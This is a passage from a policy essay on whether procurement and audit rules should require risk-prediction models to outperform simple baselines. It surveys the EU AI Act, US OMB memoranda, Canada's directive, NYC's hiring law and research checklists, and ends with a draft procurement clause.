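Keeping the simple model by default until a complex one is proven better can also harm patients. Most tests are too small to detect a modest gain, so this rule would often keep a worse model in use. eCART's lead over bedside scores was large enough that it would have passed, but smaller real gains might not. Complex models also aren't always expensive. Cantrell and colleagues expect pretrained models for tables to remove some of the work of preparing data and choosing a method, and an agency with a capable analyst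 may be able to run one at almost no extra cost.

These objections defeat a rule that requires statistical significance from complex models and nothing from simple ones, but they have less force against a rule that requires a comparison. The housing agency needs to know roughly how many more tenants the model finds and at what extra cost, but it doesn't have to presume that the points rule is better. Because the extra cost is certain and the benefit isn't, there is a reason to ask whoever wants to spend the money to supply the evidence. That reason no longer applies if the complex model costs nothing extra, needs no new data and meets the agency's other conditions. The agency should then use whichever method has the higher net benefit.

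## What procurement and audit rules require, and what they could require

An agency can test a vendor's model only if the vendor hands over the scores, and vendors seldom volunteer a comparison with a cheaper method. Laws, purchasing rules and professional standards could require one. Rules for risk models can impose four different duties, which people easily confuse:

1. report how accurate the model is
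2. test it for bias
3. justify using AI at all
4. show that it predicts better than a stated baseline.

The EU's AI Act, US federal memoranda on AI, Canada's directive on automated decisions, US rules on health-record software and New York City's hiring law each impose at least one of the first three duties, but none imposes the fourth.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in schools, hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission online edition), but does not define "appropriate". Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but providers don't have to compare their systems with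 anything.

A provider could therefore declare a high accuracy figure for a system that does no better than a constant forecast. In Broward County, COMPAS was right about violent reoffending 89% of the time, the same as a forecast that nobody would reoffend violently. Declaring that 89% would meet the duty to declare. A regulator could still decide that such a system isn't appropriately accurate, but the article doesn't require that reading.

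Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include the rationale for key design choices, signed test reports, potentially discriminatory impacts, accuracy for specific groups of people, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. It doesn't require the provider to have tried a simpler model, though a conscientious provider might mention one it had rejected. The documentation is meant for regulators, so a buyer may see only the instructions for use.

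Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score credit applicants, to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks of harm, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. A housing agency could complete this assessment without finding out whether its caseworkers' points rule would do as well as the new system.

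These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as school, credit and parole decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A system in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, counts as an AI system, it could run unchanged until then.

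The same regulation makes bias testing easier by allowing a wider range of providers and users to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The EU could require systems to be compared with simple baselines without amending the Act again. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and it could say there that a system is appropriately accurate only if it predicts better than the best of a few stated baselines. The bodies writing the Act's technical standards, which are late, could include the same test.

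### US federal memoranda

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.

OMB memo M-25-21 comes closest to requiring a comparison with a baseline. Before an agency deploys a "high-impact" system, it must complete an impact assessment that states the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". That makes the rule already in use the baseline. But the agency may support its claim with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and the benefit can be a lower cost or a better customer experience. A paragraph explaining that the system will be faster could be enough to meet the requirement.

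The comparison also leaves out any simple rule that the agency isn't using. If officials currently decide case by case, the agency only has to compare the model with those officials. Formulas often beat unaided judgement, so a complex model could pass easily and still predict no better than a sum of a few features.

Elsewhere the memorandum does say that agency policies should aim to advance models that need less data and computing and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". But an agency can hold this preference for simplicity without measuring what a simpler model would achieve.

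Many risk scores may also fall outside these duties. A system is high-impact only when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, so an agency can argue that a score is only advice. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Small, short pilots are also exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements for stated reasons.

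M-25-21's definition of AI covers learned models, however simple, but excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Among simple baselines, a two-feature logistic regression is therefore covered, while a points rule designed by caseworkers is not. This gives agencies a small incentive to choose the points rule, because it involves less paperwork. But an agency that does so also has no duty under the memorandum to check whether the rule is accurate or biased.

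*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB memo M-25-22, 2025) gives a federal agency most of what it needs to run a baseline test. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. OMB also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it. These terms apply to contracts from tenders issued since about October 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then, except for national security systems.

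An agency with such a contract could already run the comparison, but M-25-22 doesn't require it to. The memorandum uses "baseline performance" to mean the performance of the AI system itself, which the agency needs to know before it can pay for improvements. It also says contracts must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" test results, but a vendor can still negotiate a ban on disclosing them to anyone else.

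OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds contract terms for buying language models. Its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Both concern the content of a model's answers, so a language model that turns case notes into risk scores could satisfy both and still predict no better than a baseline that uses a single feature.

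### Canada, health records and hiring in New York

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, goes further than the others in making agencies justify automation. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels of impact. Its questions cover why the department wants to automate and whether it considered non-automated alternatives. Departments must also test data and models for unintended bias and publish information on how effective their systems are. But the question about alternatives covers only non-automated ones, so a department can answer it without considering a simple automated method, such as a points rule in a spreadsheet. The answers help set the level of impact, and the department doesn't have to show that the alternative would have done worse.

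In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they supply. These included measures of validity and fairness, both in the developer's test data and in any external data. A hospital could learn that a deterioration score has an AUC of 0.81, but the rule didn't require the developer to disclose that NEWS, a simple points score, gets 0.83 on the same patients. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

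New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools, but it doesn't require evidence that the tools identify good employees. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use such a tool to screen candidates have needed a "bias audit" of it, done by an independent auditor within the past year, and have had to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A tool that chose candidates at random would do very well in this audit, because it would select every group at about the same rate.

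### Checklists for medical models and machine learning research

Professional standards for researchers are a little more demanding, though most of them don't require comparison with a simple baseline either. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explain how their model relates to existing ones. If they compared several models, they describe how, but they don't have to include a simple one.

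PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies. Its questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A neural network study can rate well on all of them even if the researchers never fitted a logistic regression, because researchers can soundly develop and test a model that isn't needed.

The REFORMS checklist comes closest to what a buyer needs. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published it in 2024 for research that uses machine learning in any field, and one item has researchers explain why the baselines they compared their models with are appropriate. Cantrell and colleagues attach a completed checklist to their study of 484 life outcomes, in which a one-feature regression did nearly as well as thousands of models. However, REFORMS is voluntary, and it governs how researchers report a comparison, so a study can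 satisfy it even if the model loses to its baseline.

| Rule or standard | Report accuracy | Test for bias | Justify using AI | Beat a stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US memoranda | Test before use | Assess impacts | Partly, against existing processes | No |
| Canada's directive | Publish effectiveness | Yes | Yes, against non-automated processes | No |
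| US health-record rule (2024) | Yes | Report fairness measures | No | No |
| New York City hiring law | No | Yes | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Report subgroups | Explain the purpose | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers check the measures | Reviewers check fairness | No | No |
| REFORMS | Yes | No | No | Compare, but no need to win |

### Proposals to make the comparison compulsory

Several researchers have argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to deploy a complex model. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the broadest case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about algorithms that make decisions by predicting individuals' futures, and studied eight consequential examples in depth. They found that the same criticisms applied to all eight, including that accurate predictions may not lead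 to good decisions and that some outcomes are hard to predict. They want developers to provide evidence that deployment is justified, and they list critical questions for people who want to contest a system. Their argument also applies to simple models, since a points score used to decide parole raises many of the same problems.

Cynthia Rudin made two narrower proposals in 2019. The first would ban black-box models (those too complicated or secret for people to follow) from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The second, weaker proposal would require an organisation introducing a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The first needs a definition of "equally well", because two models almost never perform identically. The second would be easier to enforce, but it leaves the seller to build the interpretable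 model, and a seller has no reason to build a good one.

Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, propose using simple rules grounded in knowledge of the field as benchmarks. A complex algorithm would qualify for supporting human decisions only if it was at least as accurate and transparent as the simple rule. They cite a comparison on 64 classification tasks in which two kinds of simple rule misclassified 20.9% of cases on average and a standard classification tree misclassified 20.4%. The tree was more accurate than the simple rules on easy tasks but less accurate on hard ones.

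That evidence supports using simple rules as benchmarks, but a single classification tree is a weak representative of modern methods. Another of their examples is about predicting magistrates' bail decisions rather than risk. In two London courts, rules with three features predicted these decisions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 79% for weighted sums of 25 features. These figures don't measure how well either method predicts which defendants would offend on bail. The demand for equal transparency is also too strict for some purposes. It could keep eCART, the best of the six deterioration scores at Yale New Haven, off hospital wards even though far more of its alerts were right.

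### Agencies that changed course

Few public agencies are known to have replaced a risk model after a formal comparison with a simpler one. Kentucky came close in 2013, when it adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine facts from existing records, such as age and earlier convictions. It replaced a pretrial score that relied partly on an interview with the defendant. The new score's developers had found that interview answers didn't improve predictions beyond those nine facts. They were testing their own product, but their finding let the state drop the interview questions as well as simplify its formula.

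Police departments have dropped PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would occur, without testing it against a baseline. According to a news report that Katsikopoulos and Canellas quote, many stopped using it because it did not reduce crime and mostly told them what patrolling officers already knew. The second reason amounts to an informal baseline test, with the officers' knowledge as the baseline. In Los Angeles, where the police department had helped to develop the software, an internal audit found too little data to tell whether it had reduced crime. The company's chief executive replied that it was nearly impossible to attribute a rise or fall in crime to any one thing. A department that accepts this cannot evaluate what it bought, so departments have good reason to agree on a measurable outcome before signing a contract.

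A clear case of a simple baseline beating a well-known model comes from outside government purchasing. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many people were visiting doctors with flu symptoms. Katsikopoulos and colleagues later found that using the most recent figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as the estimate was more accurate. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Anyone could have run that comparison quickly, because the official figures were public.

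### What a requirement could contain

Before it sees any bids, the buyer should state in the tender which baseline rule vendors' models have to beat. If it waits, a vendor will suggest one. The buyer should choose the rule based on its own earlier cases, so that the rule is a good one and nobody picks it for how it performs in the final test.

The tender should require a score for each person as well as totals. When an agency can't see inside a model, M-25-21 already suggests getting these scores by querying the service, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. Sending data to the vendor seems to conflict with M-25-22's advice to keep test data from the vendor. The agency can largely resolve this by sending the features and withholding the outcomes, since a vendor can't tune a model to outcomes it has never seen.

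Someone other than the people who want the purchase should run the baseline test, using the buyer's own cases. M-25-21 allows the independent reviewer of an impact assessment to work for the agency if they weren't involved in development. This is a sensible minimum for a baseline test too, because a small agency may have a statistician in another department but no money for an outside firm.

The buyer should state how much the model must outperform the simpler rule, and buy the simpler rule if the model falls short. Otherwise, the buyer can file the comparison and buy the model anyway.

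Agencies should repeat the test after every update that can change scores. Publishing the result lets the people affected see why the agency chose its method, and it saves other agencies some of the work. The M-25-22 repository of purchasing advice is open only to the executive branch, so a county or school district can't use it.

Central purchasing bodies can introduce such terms without new legislation. The US General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, issued an AI clause in autumn 2026 as a deviation from the existing acquisition regulation (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested during public comment (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Vendors would presumably lobby over a baseline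 clause too, most likely over the choice of baseline and the right to publish.

### A model clause

The following draft would need adapting to local procurement law.

> Before inviting bids, the Agency shall publish a schedule stating the decision, the outcome, the number of people it can select or the risk threshold, the reference rule and the margin. The Supplier shall provide a score for every case in the Agency's test set, and the Agency shall not disclose the outcomes to the Supplier. An evaluator with no interest in the award shall compare the Supplier's system with the reference rule on the same cases and report the difference with a 95% interval, along with both methods' error rates for each group named in the schedule. If the system's estimated advantage is below the margin, the Agency shall use the reference rule. If the estimate reaches the margin but the lower end of the interval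 does not, the contract shall last no more than one year. The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any change that could alter scores. The Agency shall repeat the test before using the new version to score anyone, and may keep the earlier version. The Agency shall publish the schedule and the evaluator's results, but the Supplier need not disclose how its system calculates scores.

Under the fourth paragraph, the agency decides whether the model's lead is large enough to justify buying it, which statistical significance is a poor way to judge. In the invented housing example, the model's lead was 20 tenants, with an interval of roughly 0 to 40. The agency keeps its points rule if the required margin is 50 tenants, but may buy the model for a year and then review the decision if the margin is 20. A longer contract would require stronger evidence because it is harder to reverse.

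An agency starting a new programme has no past outcomes to test on. It could still publish the schedule, use the reference rule for the first year, and run the vendor's system in parallel, with its scores hidden from staff.

### Cost to small agencies

The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with little money or technical capacity may struggle to build the safeguards that richer ones can, even though some of their tools have the greatest impact on poor and marginalised people. A compulsory test would add to that burden and would often be inconclusive. The housing agency needed records on about 19,000 tenants to have a good chance of detecting a lead of 20 per 10,000, and a housing authority with 2,000 tenants would need nine or ten years to collect that many.

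Pooling data would solve much of this problem. Ten such authorities could together reach the required number in one year, and a state or national body could run the test for all of them. The average result might not hold in every town, so each authority should still check the model's calibration on its own tenants. Small contracts could be exempt, because a $30,000 test would add 3% to a five-year contract worth $1 million but would cost three times as much as a $10,000 subscription. An agency that can't afford to test an expensive model can use the points rule until somebody else has tested the model.

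### Trade secrecy

Vendors often refuse to reveal how their models work, but an evaluator needs only the models' scores to test them against a baseline. A vendor may still fear that a rival could use a large set of scores to copy its model. The agency can address that concern by keeping the individual scores confidential and publishing only the counts.

Secrecy matters more to the person being scored. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his high COMPAS score, but he could not inspect the formula. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score and required future reports to carry a written warning. Katsikopoulos and Canellas point out that the court relied on validation studies from other states or from the vendor. A local baseline test would show judges whether the score adds anything to the defendant's age and record, which a warning to be careful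 does not.

Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property normally encourages companies to invest in research. They argue that criminal justice doesn't need this incentive, because academics have been willing to build equally accurate models that a judge could memorise. This argument is convincing for reoffending scores, where simple models have repeatedly done as well, but less so for hospital records or medical images, where companies have built models that nobody has matched with a points score.

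### Gaming the test

A buyer that has already chosen a vendor could set a weak baseline, such as the base rate. Publishing the schedule before bids arrive lets others see this. A rule could also require the baseline to include at least the agency's current practice and a small regression. Because the schedule fixes the baseline in advance, a rival vendor or campaign group can't replace it after the test with one that happened to score better.

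Agencies can also avoid a test by describing a system in a way that exempts it, for example by calling its score advisory. But an agency has no reason to pay for a score it believes its officials ignore, so a baseline rule should cover any score that officials see when they decide about a person.

### Benefits other than accuracy

A vendor may fairly say that its product does more than predict. It might fill in forms automatically, keep records for appeals or tell caseworkers what kind of help a tenant needs. The buyer can account for such a benefit in the margin by putting a value on it beforehand. If the housing agency's system would save staff time worth $60,000 a year, better predictions have to justify only $140,000 of the extra $200,000 annual cost. At $4,000 per tenant found, the margin falls from 50 to 35. The model's estimated lead of 20 is still too small, but the interval now includes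 the margin, so the agency would have a reason to repeat the test with more tenants.

Some benefits don't depend on the prediction, and the agency could buy them separately. A system that saves time by filling in forms would save the same time if it displayed the score from the agency's own points rule, so the tender can invite vendors to quote a price for the software with that rule in place of their model.
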